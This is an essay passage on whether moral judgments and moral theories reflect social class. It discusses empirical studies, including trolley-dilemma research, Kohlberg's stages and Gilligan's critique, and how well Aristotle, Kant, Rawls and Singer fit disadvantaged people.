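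*Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) disputes this conclusion. The interviewers asked whether anyone was "hurt", which is a narrower word than "harmed". They asked it after a story about a girl who hurt a boy by pushing him off a swing, so listeners may have thought only of injuries. The word "anyone" also directs attention to individual people, so a devout listener might have answered no while believing that the act harmed God, the community or the natural order. The interviewers also told people to imagine watching the act, and some may have condemned it because imagining it distressed them, which is arguably a harm too.

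The criticism is persuasive up to a point. The question's wording may have discouraged participants from naming the country, the flag itself or the dead mother's spirit as a victim, but a few did so anyway.

More importantly, the criticism disputes why lower-class participants condemned the acts, not that they did so far more often. If the criticism is right, the classes may agree that harm is wrong but disagree about what can be harmed. That would matter for the debate about whether morality has one foundation or several, but it matters less for the charge against elite ethics. A philosopher who writes that "we" regard harmless private acts as nobody else's business is still reporting a judgment that these students mostly shared and their neighbors mostly did not, whatever the neighbors' reasons.

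### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Most modern moral philosophers write little about disgust and disrespect. They write much more about killing one person to save several, because the question divides utilitarians from Kantians. In the standard trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone hits a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian has no obvious reason to treat the cases differently. Kantians often accept the switch and reject the push, because pushing the stranger uses him as a mere means.

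In *For Whom Do the Ends Justify the Means?* (2013), Côté, Piff and Willer put both dilemmas to 277 Americans recruited online. They measured class by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "I have enough money to buy things I want". Overall, 32 percent approved of the push and 69 percent of the switch. Higher-class people were more likely to approve of the push, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity, religiosity and politics, but class made no significant difference to judgments about the switch.

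Côté and colleagues suspected that richer people feel less empathy for the person who is sacrificed. In a second study, they let 229 people take up to five "experiment dollars", which were entries in a prize draw, from one participant. Each dollar taken would give two dollars to each of three others. People with higher incomes took more and reported less compassion for the person who lost out, which partly explained the difference. But the correlation between income and the amount taken was weak (0.16), so income accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation.

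In a third study, the researchers asked some participants to imagine how the loser would feel, and the link between income and taking then weakened. That experiment had only 91 participants, and another team has since repeated it twice with larger samples. Imagining the loser's feelings did not change the link in the first repetition, with 226 people, but weakened it in the second, with 295, much as in the original. Combining all three experiments gives an effect a little over half the original size, and the data are compatible with anything from the original size down to almost nothing.

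The combined results support a modest link between income and taking when nobody prompts people to feel empathy. Each step up an eight-step income scale went with taking about $0.15 more, so the richest participants would take about $1 more than the poorest, out of a possible $5. The replications did not test the footbridge dilemma.

### Two reasons for saying yes

Someone may approve of the push because five lives matter more than one, or because the thought of killing the stranger doesn't trouble them much. Only the first is a utilitarian reason. Counting every approval as utilitarian treats being less averse to causing harm as if it were the same as caring more about outcomes.

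Sociologists in Bergen and Leipzig separated concern for outcomes from aversion to harm in *Social class and moral judgment* (2024). They used process dissociation, a technique that relies on pairs of dilemmas. In an incongruent dilemma, causing harm leads to a better outcome overall, so the two conflict. In a congruent dilemma, the harm does too little good to be worth it, so both are reasons to reject it. In one pair, a pregnant woman asks a surgeon for an abortion. In the incongruent version, she will die without one and the fetus is too young to survive. In the congruent version, she is young and poor and wants to have children later.

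The technique assigns each person two numbers. U is the probability that concern for outcomes determines the answer. When it does not, D is the probability that aversion to harm leads the person to reject the act. If neither applies, the person accepts it. People therefore reject a congruent harm for either reason, but reject an incongruent one only out of aversion to harm:

- p(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D
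- p(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and the second then gives D:

- U = p(reject | congruent) − p(reject | incongruent)
- D = p(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects 90 percent of congruent harms and 50 percent of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Ben rejects 60 percent and 20 percent. His U is also 0.4, but his D is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Ben cares about outcomes exactly as much as Anna does, and he is less reluctant to hurt people. But a test made up only of dilemmas like the footbridge would classify him as more utilitarian than Anna, because he accepts far more of the harms that lead to better outcomes.

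The sociologists gave five such pairs to members of a German online panel and analyzed responses from 2,515 of them, measuring class by income, education and occupational prestige. People one standard deviation higher in class scored only 0.01 higher on U, but 0.03 lower on D. Higher-class people were therefore a little more like Ben than like Anna. Their slightly higher U was associated mainly with better scores on a short test of puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong, and only slightly with lower empathy. Neither explained the difference in D, nor did the importance people placed on being a moral person.

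These effects are very small. The correlation between class and D was about −0.10, so class accounts for around 1 percent of the differences between people in D. The study may understate the effect somewhat, because the researchers had to estimate the occupational prestige of nearly half of the participants from their other answers. Still, of all the characteristics they examined, only sex was a stronger predictor of D than class.

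The method also depends on the researchers' assumptions about what each kind of reasoning recommends, and the abortion pair shows that these can be wrong. Higher-class people were more likely to approve of both abortions, and the difference was larger in the congruent case, where it should have been smaller. This is probably because they had more liberal views about abortion, which has little to do with weighing outcomes against harm.

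Class matters much more to judgments about eating a dog than to judgments about killing a stranger. This is probably in part because Haidt and colleagues compared students with people who had much less education, while the German researchers looked at the whole range in between. The subject matter also seems important. Most people in every class have learned that it is wrong to kill, and a dilemma only tests how firmly they hold to this when lives are at stake. Rules about food, sex, flags and the dead vary much more between communities. If the subject matter does make a difference, a narrow social base would do the least damage to theories of when people may kill, and the most to claims about which parts of life morality covers.

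### Different judgments and better judgments

None of this shows that one class judges better than another. Related research did seem to support the view that wealth makes people worse. In 2012, Paul Piff, one of the researchers behind the footbridge study, and his colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and that upper-class people were more likely to lie in negotiations and to cheat for a prize. Their work received wide press coverage.

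Later researchers have often failed to reproduce this result. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior (2023)* reports a direct replication of the crosswalk study in a small Austrian town. Of 374 drivers, 72 failed to stop for the pedestrian, and drivers of expensive cars were not significantly more likely to fail to stop. At an unmarked crossing in Innsbruck, where drivers had no legal duty to stop, about half of 365 drivers let the pedestrian cross, again regardless of the car. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, repeated two of Piff's field studies and also found no evidence that people of higher status behave worse. Some other studies have confirmed the original finding, and some have found richer people more generous than poorer ones. A car is a crude measure of its driver's class, but the evidence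 overall does not support a general claim that the rich behave worse.

Even a reliable difference in behavior would not show whose moral judgments are more accurate, since people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. The differences in judgment do not show this either. A defender of educated people's intuitions could point to their higher scores on the reasoning puzzles, and a critic could point to their lower empathy. But skill at puzzles is not moral insight, and empathy for the one person who loses can distract from the three who gain. Deciding who is right about the case requires an argument about the case itself.

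The results from Brazil and Philadelphia are particularly awkward for anyone who thinks that disadvantaged people are generally better moral judges. Most of the lower-class adults wanted people stopped or punished for private acts that, in the stories as told, injured nobody. Many critics of elite ethics would side with the students about this. They could still make the more limited claim, developed by standpoint theorists, that poorer people know more about particular matters, such as what it is like to depend on an employer's goodwill.

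The students' tolerance doesn't show that they are more enlightened, either. It might come from practice in asking whether disgust is a good reason to condemn something, or from living among people who can afford privacy and need little from their neighbors. Both explanations fit the data, and a debunking argument would need evidence for the second. Jaggar and Tobin make the related point that surveys can show what people believe but not whether those beliefs are justified. A philosopher who learns that most people reject one of her intuitions has a reason to argue for it instead of presenting it as obvious, but not yet a reason to give it up.

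Claiming that one group reasons better about morality than another requires a scale that measures more than how closely people resemble its inventor. Critics doubted that the scale proposed by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg did this.

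## Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning and Gilligan's objection

Kohlberg believed that people in every society develop morally through the same stages in the same order, and that each stage is a better way of reasoning than the one before it. His first evidence came from boys in one American city. According to Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, Kohlberg had attended a private high school whose students were usually wealthy. A critic could argue from these facts alone that the theory's authorship was narrow. But psychologists then spent decades testing the theory on people unlike Kohlberg or the boys, and few of the theories that philosophers defend have been tested this way.

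### A stolen drug and six stages

Kohlberg's core sample included poorer families but no girls. Crain describes it as 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16, from middle-class and lower-class families in Chicago. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, put the number at 84.

Kohlberg asked the boys about nine moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a woman is dying, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only about half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for less. Should Heinz break in and steal it? As EBSCO's *Gender and Morality* explains, Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons, not whether they said yes or no. He sorted those reasons into six stages. The right-hand column of the table gives an imaginary answer for each stage.

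| Stage | What makes an act right | A possible answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying rules and authorities, and avoiding punishment | He shouldn't, because he'll go to prison. |
| 2 | Serving one's own needs through fair exchange | He should, if he needs his wife. |
| 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of those close to one | A good husband wouldn't let her die. |
| 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping society going | If desperate people can rob shops, the law will collapse. |
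| 5 | Respecting basic rights and the social contract that protects them | Her right to life comes before his right to property. |
| 6 | Following universal principles that respect everyone equally | He should do it, and should do the same for a stranger. |

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the middle two conventional and the last two postconventional. He thought people move up when their current way of thinking fails to make sense of a moral problem. As they move up, they take into account first only themselves, then also people close to them, then their whole society, and finally anyone at all.

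Kohlberg made the psychological claim that people develop through the stages in order, and the philosophical claim that the later stages give more adequate judgments. The philosophical claim depends on a view of what morality is. At Stage 6, people treat others as ends in themselves and never simply as means, which is Kant's formula. Stage 5 combines a social contract with the greatest good for the greatest number. The top of the scale therefore consists of theories that philosophers were already teaching, with Kantian impartial justice above the rest. Kohlberg's reason for this ranking was that someone who has considered everybody's position has overlooked less than someone who has considered only their family's. But interviews can show only that people reach a stage late, not that the stage is better.

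### Twenty years of interviews

Kohlberg and his colleagues kept interviewing 58 of the boys every three or four years for two decades. In *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues reported that none of the boys skipped a stage and that they moved backward in only about 4 percent of cases. The theory could have failed this test, because the boys might have jumped from Stage 2 to Stage 4 or drifted up and down. But the test was slightly easier than it looks, because Kohlberg had already revised his stage definitions. He did so partly because some of the boys had seemed to slip back to Stage 2 in college under an earlier scoring system.

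Few of the Chicago men reached Stage 5, even in their thirties. Stage 6 was supposed to complete everyone's moral development, but Kohlberg found so little evidence of it, there or elsewhere, that he eventually dropped it from his scoring manual.

Scores were higher among men from higher-class families and men with more education. Kohlberg had already concluded in 1968, according to study notes from the education company tutor2u, that middle-class children move through the stages faster and further than working-class children. If the scale measures how good people's moral reasoning is, then better-off people reason better about morality. A critic might reply that the scale measures how well people have learned to talk like their teachers. Education could plausibly improve both, so a correlation between schooling and scores cannot show which one the scale measures.

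### Gilligan's different voice

The psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, was more concerned with sex than with class. In her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, she argued that psychologists had built their theories of development from the lives of men and, when women did not fit these theories, concluded that something was wrong with the women.

Gilligan's best-known example compares two 11-year-olds, Jake and Amy, who discussed the Heinz dilemma. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought that he shouldn't steal it but shouldn't let his wife die either. She worried that if he went to prison, no one would look after his wife when she got sick again, and suggested that he borrow the money or talk to the druggist again. On Kohlberg's scale, Amy scored a full stage lower than Jake. Gilligan thought that Amy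 understood the problem but saw it as a relationship that had broken down, whereas Jake saw two rights in conflict.

Gilligan also interviewed 29 women who were deciding whether to have an abortion. They talked mostly about selfishness, responsibility and whom they would hurt. She described their thinking as developing from concern for their own survival, through a belief that goodness means self-sacrifice, to a form of care that included themselves. MoralEdK12, a website on moral education, contrasts justice, the instruction not to treat others unfairly, with care, the instruction not to turn away from someone in need.

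Superson writes in *Feminist Ethics* (2024) that Gilligan found females largely at Stage 3 and males largely at Stage 6. This cannot accurately describe anyone's scores, since so few people reach even Stage 5. Superson also explains that Gilligan considered neither perspective superior and compared them to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit.

### What happened to the difference between the sexes

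Researchers have since examined whether Kohlberg's scale underrates women, whether women and men reason differently, and whether the scale leaves out part of morality. These questions have different answers, though Gilligan's supporters and critics have often treated them as one.

There is little evidence that the scale underrates women. *From ethics of care to psychology of care* describes the psychologist Lawrence Walker's 1984 review of 61 studies. Walker found no general difference between the sexes in childhood or adulthood, so Amy's low score was not typical of girls. In the studies where men did score higher, they were also better educated than the women. On another test of moral reasoning, which asks people to rate reasons instead of producing their own, women do slightly better than men.

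Walker's result is also relevant to class. A gap that looked like a bias against women turned out to reflect schooling, which suggests that the scale more persistently favors educated people, many more of whom were men in the past.

Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), combined the research on whether women rely more on care and men more on justice. They measured the gap with a statistic called *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much people of the same sex typically differ from one another:

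d = (men's average − women's average) / standard deviation within each sex

Women used care reasoning more (*d* = −0.28), and men used justice reasoning more (*d* = 0.19). *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (Hyde, 2005) lists 160 reports on care and 95 on justice. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a *d* of −0.28 means that the average woman uses care reasoning more than about 61 percent of men do, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Knowing someone's sex therefore helps very little in predicting how they will reason. Snarey and Samuelson add that the differences researchers do find have more to do with the situation than with sex.

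Gilligan rejected Walker's conclusion. She replied that men sometimes consider care but usually define and resolve moral problems in terms of justice, while girls and women focus on care. Jaffee and Hyde's results support her on the direction of the difference but not on its size.

More recent surveys raise a different problem for Gilligan. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026) reports answers to a questionnaire on moral values from 348,660 people in 67 countries, about three-quarters of them in the United States. Women scored higher than men on care, but they also scored higher on fairness. If women favored care and men favored justice, men should have scored higher on fairness. The participants found the questionnaire online, so they do not represent their countries, and valuing fairness is not the same as reasoning in terms of rights. Still, the researchers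 found the same pattern in an independent international sample of 11,969 people, with a smaller gap on care.

### What the scale left out

Gilligan had a stronger case when she argued that Kohlberg had neglected care. Kohlberg maintained that his model of justice already included it. Snarey and Samuelson, who generally admire his work, conclude that it does not. They cite studies showing that both men and women use an ethic of care and that neither Kohlberg's interviews nor his scoring manual represents it adequately.

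One of Kohlberg's own examples suggests why. He held up a woman he called Joan, who worked with young people in the custody of a juvenile court, as a model of postconventional reasoning. She let one of them escape to a better home in another state, paid the bus fare, and lost her job for it. Kohlberg took her actions as respect for universal rights. A reader of Gilligan could just as easily say that Joan refused to turn away from a child in need.

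So Gilligan found a real omission by listening to women, although it was not specific to women. This is a good argument for drawing on a wide range of people's experience, because a theorist may learn something from a neglected group that is true of everyone, including the people already studied. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, for instance, took the dispute to be about how anyone should think of other people, as bearers of equal rights or as individuals with particular histories.

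### Whose different voice

Critics soon accused Gilligan of repeating Kohlberg's mistake. Superson reports objections that her sample was inadequate to support her conclusions, that education might explain the differences she saw, and that she reinforced stereotypes of women as emotional. Superson also notes that the moral theory that grew out of Gilligan's work reflects the experience of white, middle-class women, at least more than it reflects men's, so it may not reflect the experience of other women.

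The anthropologist Carol Stack found evidence for this doubt among African Americans who had moved back from northern cities to the rural South. The men and women she studied described their moral obligations in much the same way, and both saw themselves as bound to their relatives and responsible for them. Stack suggested that economic hardship had brought the sexes closer together. If so, the contrast between a caring woman and an independent man may describe families that can afford to have one person go out and compete while another stays home. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams also objected to the idea that women share a single moral voice.

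Gilligan can partly answer this. The women in her abortion study came from different social classes and ethnic backgrounds. But she mostly compared women with men, and did not examine whether poorer women or Black women reasoned differently from the other women. A researcher who interviews a varied group can still miss what is distinctive about some of them by grouping them in the wrong categories.

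Meanwhile, feminist philosophers had begun to develop the ethics of care. According to Superson, care ethicists hold that people should act from care for particular others and respond to their needs, and that no set of rules can capture how to do so. They often take a mother's relationship to her child as their model. They think theories of justice were designed for dealings between strangers in public life, where men predominated.

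The sharpest objections came from other feminists. Sarah Hoagland pointed out that a mother's care for her child goes unreciprocated, which makes it a worrying model for relations between adults. Claudia Card suggested that some of women's caring may be misplaced gratitude toward men with the power to abuse or protect them. Her suggestion resembles the debunking argument, but applies to the moral outlook of disadvantaged people. An ethic drawn from women's experience may still benefit men if that experience includes learning to serve them, much as Epictetus's teaching could have suited a slave-owner.

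Care ethicists reply that nobody can end women's oppression without first attending to women's experience. Their critics agree, but want to examine that experience critically before building a theory on it. Superson says that most feminists have given up on care as a complete replacement for theories of justice, although some, such as Eva Kittay and Virginia Held, have continued to develop it.

### A village without Stage 5

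While Gilligan was studying women's moral reasoning, other psychologists were using Kohlberg's dilemmas abroad. For *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning* (1981), Harkness, Edwards and Super interviewed 12 men in a Kipsigis farming community of 54 households in western Kenya. The Kipsigis traditionally settle disputes at neighborhood meetings led by respected senior men. In one case the researchers knew of, two grown sons had beaten their father because he refused to share his land with them. The sons had violated his authority, but he had failed in his duty to provide for them.

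Six of the 12 men were leaders whom their neighbors often asked to help settle disputes. The other six were similar in age, schooling, religion and wealth but did not have this role. Harkness interviewed them about three of Kohlberg's dilemmas, adapted for Kenya, as though they were cases that might come before a meeting. Both groups mostly reached the same verdicts, and four men in each thought it right to steal the drug. But the leaders' reasons scored higher. They talked about the good of the whole community, while the others talked more about power and benefits to oneself. In five of the six matched pairs, the leader outscored the other man. A man's score also correlated strongly (0.72) with how many of the participants named him among the most respected and honest men in the community.

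This is impressive support for the lower part of the scale. Kohlberg devised it for American boys, yet its scores roughly matched Kenyan farmers' judgments of which neighbors were morally wise. But none of the men used Stage 5 or Stage 6 reasoning, and only four used any Stage 4. Twelve men are too few to prove much, but Harkness and colleagues cite studies in Turkey, the Bahamas, Nigeria and elsewhere in which adults in small communities where everybody knows one another also did not seem to reach the top two stages.

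The American psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries in 1985 and found much the same pattern. The first four stages appeared in virtually every cultural group. Some Stage 5 reasoning, which appeals to principles, appeared in every complex society with an elaborate education system, including India, Japan and Taiwan, but not in traditional villages. In 2007 John Gibbs, Snarey and colleagues again found support for the first four stages in later studies from more than 20 countries, which used a questionnaire that measures only those stages. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, likewise concluded that the criteria for a sequence of stages hold across cultures, but doubted that the theory applies universally.

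### A gap in the people or a fault in the scale

Kohlberg's followers can attribute the missing stages to a lack of opportunity. On his theory, people develop by meeting moral problems that their current thinking cannot handle, and a farmer whose neighbors all share his way of life may meet fewer of them. Similarly, algebra is not a Western prejudice just because nobody in a village without schools knows it. This explanation does not imply that the farmers are less intelligent, and it correctly predicts that cities and schools should bring out Stage 5 reasoning anywhere in the world.

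Harkness and colleagues think that the scale is at fault. Stages 5 and 6 presuppose a fixed code of law, formal courts and a distinction between the government and the people who run it. The Kipsigis meetings are meant to restore peace between people who will go on living side by side, and a leader can do this well without a theory of rights that are prior to society. The researchers conclude that the upper stages are an abstraction from Western ideas of law and government, which developed to manage large populations of strangers. In an earlier paper on Kenya, Carolyn Edwards recalled that Western writers had long ranked whole societies on a scale of moral progress, with so-called primitive peoples at the bottom, and that anthropologists had abandoned the practice, which Kohlberg's results could easily revive.

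The scoring could also miss principles that Kohlberg had not thought of. When Kipsigis men said that a father "must educate" his son, they meant he must pay the school fees, and Edwards had to explain this to the scorers because the two meanings would get different scores. Larger misunderstandings are harder to correct. One leader said that if the boy in a dilemma gave his father the money he had earned, the father would know that the two of them were united. The scorers rated his interview at Stage 3, the stage of good relations with people close to one. Someone who considered unity a moral principle in its own right might have rated it higher. Snarey and Samuelson report that research outside the West, and among Americans who are not of European descent, has found genuine ethical principles that the scoring manual does not include.

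Interviewing more people cannot settle this dispute. A wider sample could have refuted the order of the first four stages, but it did not. No sample could confirm or refute the superiority of the last two, because that was never a claim about how people reason. The scorers had already decided that impartial justice belongs at the top, so the low scores of villagers and the high scores of graduates are not evidence about whether it does.

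The Kipsigis interviews support both sides. One leader said that raids on neighboring peoples' cattle had once been blessed, and the herds had multiplied, but that stealing from someone you had shared food with was a sin, even if he was your enemy. The Luo and Maasai herders who lost their cattle would have had good reason to prefer a morality that also protected strangers, as Stage 6 does and the leader's view does not. But someone who wins a lawsuit against a brother may later wish the judge had cared whether the two of them would ever speak again, a concern that earned no marks under Kohlberg's manual.

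## The person a theory treats as the normal case

Kohlberg's scorers took written law and formal courts for granted, and the Kipsigis leaders scored lower as a result. Philosophical theories also rely on some picture of the people they are meant for, and that picture may fit only the privileged. This is a serious objection when a theory's principles work only for people who live as the philosopher does. Often, though, only the examples come from the philosopher's own life, and nothing important in the theory depends on them.

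### A substitution test

We can test whether a theory's principles depend on the person it treats as normal by listing the traits it assumes and applying the principles to someone who lacks one of them. If the theory assumes a healthy adult who is free and earns a wage, for example, we can apply it to a person who needs daily help to wash and eat, an enslaved person, or a woman who looks after her father without pay. If the principles give sensible answers once we change the examples, only the theory's illustrations were too narrow. If they give an absurd answer or none, the principles depended on the assumed person and need amending.

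A philosopher might illustrate the rule that people ought to keep their promises with a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But if an enslaved man promised his owner not to run away, hardly anyone today would think he did wrong by running. The rule therefore needs a condition about promises made under threat, which someone thinking only about promises between friends might never have stated. The missing condition doesn't make the rule worthless or show that comfortable people invented it for their own benefit.

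A critic who uses this test still has to argue that the theory ought to cover the new case, since a theory of fair auctions, for example, can reasonably leave out infants. The critic also has to know enough about the new person's life to notice when the theory's answer is absurd.

### Aristotle's man of leisure

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that happiness is activity that expresses virtue, and that it depends on leisure. In the *Politics* he adds that the citizens of the best city will not be craftsmen, traders or farmers, because people need leisure to develop virtue and take part in politics. His portrait of the great-souled man, who rightly thinks himself worthy of great honors, fits the same leisured class. He readily helps others but is ashamed to receive help, asks for almost nothing, and would rather own beautiful things than useful ones.

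Much of Aristotle's theory of virtue still applies if the great-souled man is replaced by the enslaved woman who weaves his clothes, because she too can be brave or cowardly, generous or stingy. But if needing help is shameful, she would have to be ashamed of her whole life, and so would an infant, an invalid, and the great-souled man himself at eighty. Aristotle seems to have mistaken a rich man's good luck in not needing help for an excellence of character.

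Alasdair MacIntyre, himself an Aristotelian, made a similar criticism in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He kept Aristotle's idea that virtues are the qualities human beings need to flourish. Since people spend much of their lives depending on one another, he argued, they need virtues for that too, such as knowing how to receive help graciously. A defender of Aristotle can therefore correct the flaw using Aristotle's own idea of virtue. But MacIntyre had to change the list of virtues to do so, which means the fault was not only in Aristotle's examples.

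Aristotle's doctrine of natural slavery looks easier to remove from his ethics. He thought that some people are slaves by nature, able to follow another person's reasoning but not to deliberate for themselves. He knew that others considered slavery unjust and merely conventional. He also recommended offering slaves their freedom as a reward, which seems inconsistent with thinking they cannot run their own lives. A defender can say that Aristotle was wrong about the facts and that his account of virtue does not depend on that mistake.

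Aristotle thought a good life requires leisure, so other people had to do work such as weaving, and slavery supplied them. He remarks that if shuttles could weave on their own, masters would not need slaves. A modern Aristotelian who rejects slavery but still thinks a good life requires leisure has to explain who will do the drudgery. If the answer is badly paid cleaners, the theory still relies on disadvantaged people to give others leisure.

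### Kant's woodcutter

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguishes active citizens, who may vote, from passive citizens, who may not. Passive citizens include apprentices, domestic servants, all women, and anyone else who relies on another private person for food and protection. He counts a private tutor and a woodcutter he hires to work in his yard as passive, but a schoolteacher as active. A European blacksmith who sells his products to the public is active, while a blacksmith in India who carries his tools from house to house is passive.

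Kant insisted that passive citizens are still free and equal as human beings, and that the law must let people work their way up to active citizenship. If we replace his independent householder with a housemaid, his basic moral principle does not change. It is still wrong to treat her merely as a means, and she has a complaint against an employer who cheats her. We only have to drop the rule that denies her a vote, and Kant himself gives a reason to drop it, because he defines a citizen's freedom as obeying only laws to which the citizen has consented.

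This repair is about as clean as a defender could hope for. But the Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld warns against simply changing Kant's "he" to "he or she", because that hides where Kant left women out, so readers don't notice which arguments need further work.

Kant's exclusion of servants from the vote also contains an insight that a defender should keep. A servant who depends on a master for food may have to vote as the master wishes, so the vote alone does not make servants independent. Kant noticed this problem but treated it as a deficiency in the servant. He could equally have concluded that masters have too much power over the people they feed, and looked for a remedy such as a secret ballot.

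### Rawls and people who need care

Rawls assumes that everyone his principles are meant for belongs among the "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", with needs and abilities in a normal range. In *A Theory of Justice* he argues that hard cases can distract us by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. He meant to work out justice among cooperating adults first and extend it later. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he admitted that his theory might not extend to people with permanent, severe disabilities.

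The American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha had severe cognitive and physical disabilities, replied in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone begins life dependent and most people become dependent again, which means dependency is not a hard case at the edge of society. Dependent people need someone to look after them, and that person, whom Kittay calls a dependency worker, can't compete for jobs and income on equal terms with people who have no such responsibility. A theory that starts from independent adults therefore misdescribes both the people who need care and the people who give it.

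The theory's treatment of carers is fairly easy to fix. Rawls measures how well off people are by their primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. To deal with people who choose not to work, he suggested counting leisure as well. Someone who surfs all day off Malibu then has eight extra hours of leisure, which stand in for the income he could have earned, and society owes him no support. But the formula would also count the eight hours a mother spends feeding and lifting her disabled son as leisure, which is absurd. Rawls could avoid this without changing his principle by counting care as work, and he did later write that raising children is socially necessary labor.

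Sesha's case is harder. Rawls thinks that people are owed justice as equals because they have a sense of justice and can form their own idea of a good life. The parties in the original position do not choose principles on behalf of a person who may never have these abilities, and counting Sesha's mother's work correctly does not change that. Kittay proposed adding care to the list of primary goods, including both care when one needs it and support when one gives it. She also proposed a further principle of justice, under which people receive care according to need and give it according to capacity, while society supports the givers. She named the idea *doulia*, after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after the baby.

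A follower of Rawls can accept all this and still keep the original position. The parties already do not know what their talents or handicaps will be, so the theory could also assume they do not know whether they will need lifelong care. Susan Moller Okin made a similar suggestion about justice within the family. But once the parties must consider people who will never contribute, Rawls can no longer describe justice simply as fair terms among those who cooperate. A defender of Aristotle could add a virtue without changing the foundation of his theory, but this revision seems to change the foundation of Rawls's, and the result may be closer to Kittay's theory than to his.

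### The person who uses the theory

A theory may also assume things about the person who applies it. In *Moral Understandings* (1998), the American philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argued that most modern moral philosophers share what she calls the theoretical-juridical model. They think of morality as a compact set of general principles, which an individual applies to the facts of a case to reach a verdict, much as a judge applies the law. This model better fits a judge or a manager, who decides cases about other people, has authority to act on the decision and can then go home. It fits a live-in nurse less well, because she more often has to work out what she can get her employer to agree to, and she goes on living with him afterwards.

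Walker's alternative, the expressive-collaborative model, treats morality as something people do together. They assign, accept and dodge responsibilities, and explain themselves to one another. A philosopher who starts there will ask who gets to hand out responsibilities and who ends up with the ones nobody wants. These questions rarely come up when a philosopher starts with a solitary judge applying a set of principles.

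A defender of principles can reply that they are not only for judges. The nurse may need a general rule about fair wages more than her employer does, since he can get what he wants without one and will probably win if they only negotiate. The defender can therefore discard the picture of the detached judge and keep the principles, provided that people in the nurse's position can also use them to make demands. But it isn't enough for a principle to lead somebody to the right verdict, because the nurse may already know that her wages are unfair and still be unable to get them raised.

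### A donor with money to spare

The best-known argument in the ethics of global poverty, Singer's case for famine relief, rests on a principle that applies to everyone but addresses only the affluent. *The Global Poor as Agents of Justice* (Deveaux 2015) quotes Andrew Kuper's description of these people as "single and fairly undifferentiated wealthy individuals".

Singer's principle still works when it is applied to one of the refugees in East Bengal instead of a wealthy individual. If she can keep a neighbor's child alive by carrying water, she ought to carry it. The principle may require little else of her, because almost anything she gave up would matter as much as the harm it prevented. It therefore does better on the substitution test than Aristotle's account of greatness or Rawls's account of who is owed justice.

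His question about how much to give suits the donor better than the refugee. She is more likely to wonder when she can safely go home, whether someone has taken her land, and why she had no say in how the camp is run. The principle doesn't conflict with any of these concerns, but a philosopher who imagines only donors may never consider them.

### Joe's kidney

Many philosophers reject Singer's conclusion, and consequentialism in general, as too demanding. This objection also has a default person, who is well off. Tim Mulgan illustrates it with a character he calls Affluent, who has already given a good deal to charity and now wants to buy expensive theater tickets.

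In 2007 the American philosopher David Sobel asked, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, whose losses count when people object that a moral theory demands too much. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of Joe's.

1. Consequentialism requires Joe to give up a kidney, because the loss to him is smaller than the gain to Sally.
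2. The objector says that this costs Joe too much, so morality can't require it.
3. A morality that lets Joe keep his kidney allows Sally to die, which is a larger cost to her.
4. If only the size of the cost mattered, Sally would have a stronger complaint against that morality than Joe has against consequentialism.
5. Nobody who makes the objection accepts this. They must therefore think that costs a theory requires someone to bear matter more than costs it permits someone to suffer.
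6. A consequentialist denies exactly that, so the objector has already rejected consequentialism before mentioning how much it demands.

Suppose that giving Sally a kidney would lower Joe's well-being by 20 units, and that going without it would lower Sally's by 100. Someone who thinks it is too demanding to require Joe to give the kidney, but not demanding at all to let him keep it while Sally dies, is relying on something besides the size of the two losses.

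The natural reply appeals to the difference between doing and allowing. Joe did not cause Sally's illness. By keeping his kidney he takes nothing from her and merely allows her to die, whereas a rule that makes him give it up takes something that is his. Many people find this convincing, and Sobel does not try to refute it. He argues instead that the objection to consequentialism now depends entirely on this distinction. It succeeds if the distinction is sound and fails if it is not, whatever the size of Joe's sacrifice.

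An older argument by Shelly Kagan supports him. Nearly everyone agrees that Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even if she will die without it. Ordinary morality therefore requires Sally to give up her life, and hardly anyone calls this excessive. People object to large sacrifices required by a duty to help, but accept even larger ones required by a duty not to harm.

An objector might instead say that "demand" means what a theory requires, so what it permits can't be a demand. Sobel replies that we may use the word that way, but we then need a reason to care more about demands than about other burdens. He imagines a morality like the ordinary one, except that anybody may do anything to Joe. This morality demands nothing special of Joe, yet he would have every reason to complain about it.

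Others object that consequentialism's demands never end, since a person could meet them all week and still owe something on Saturday. Sobel answers that people who get no help are also likely to live diminished lives without a break.

### Whether the complaint protects the comfortable

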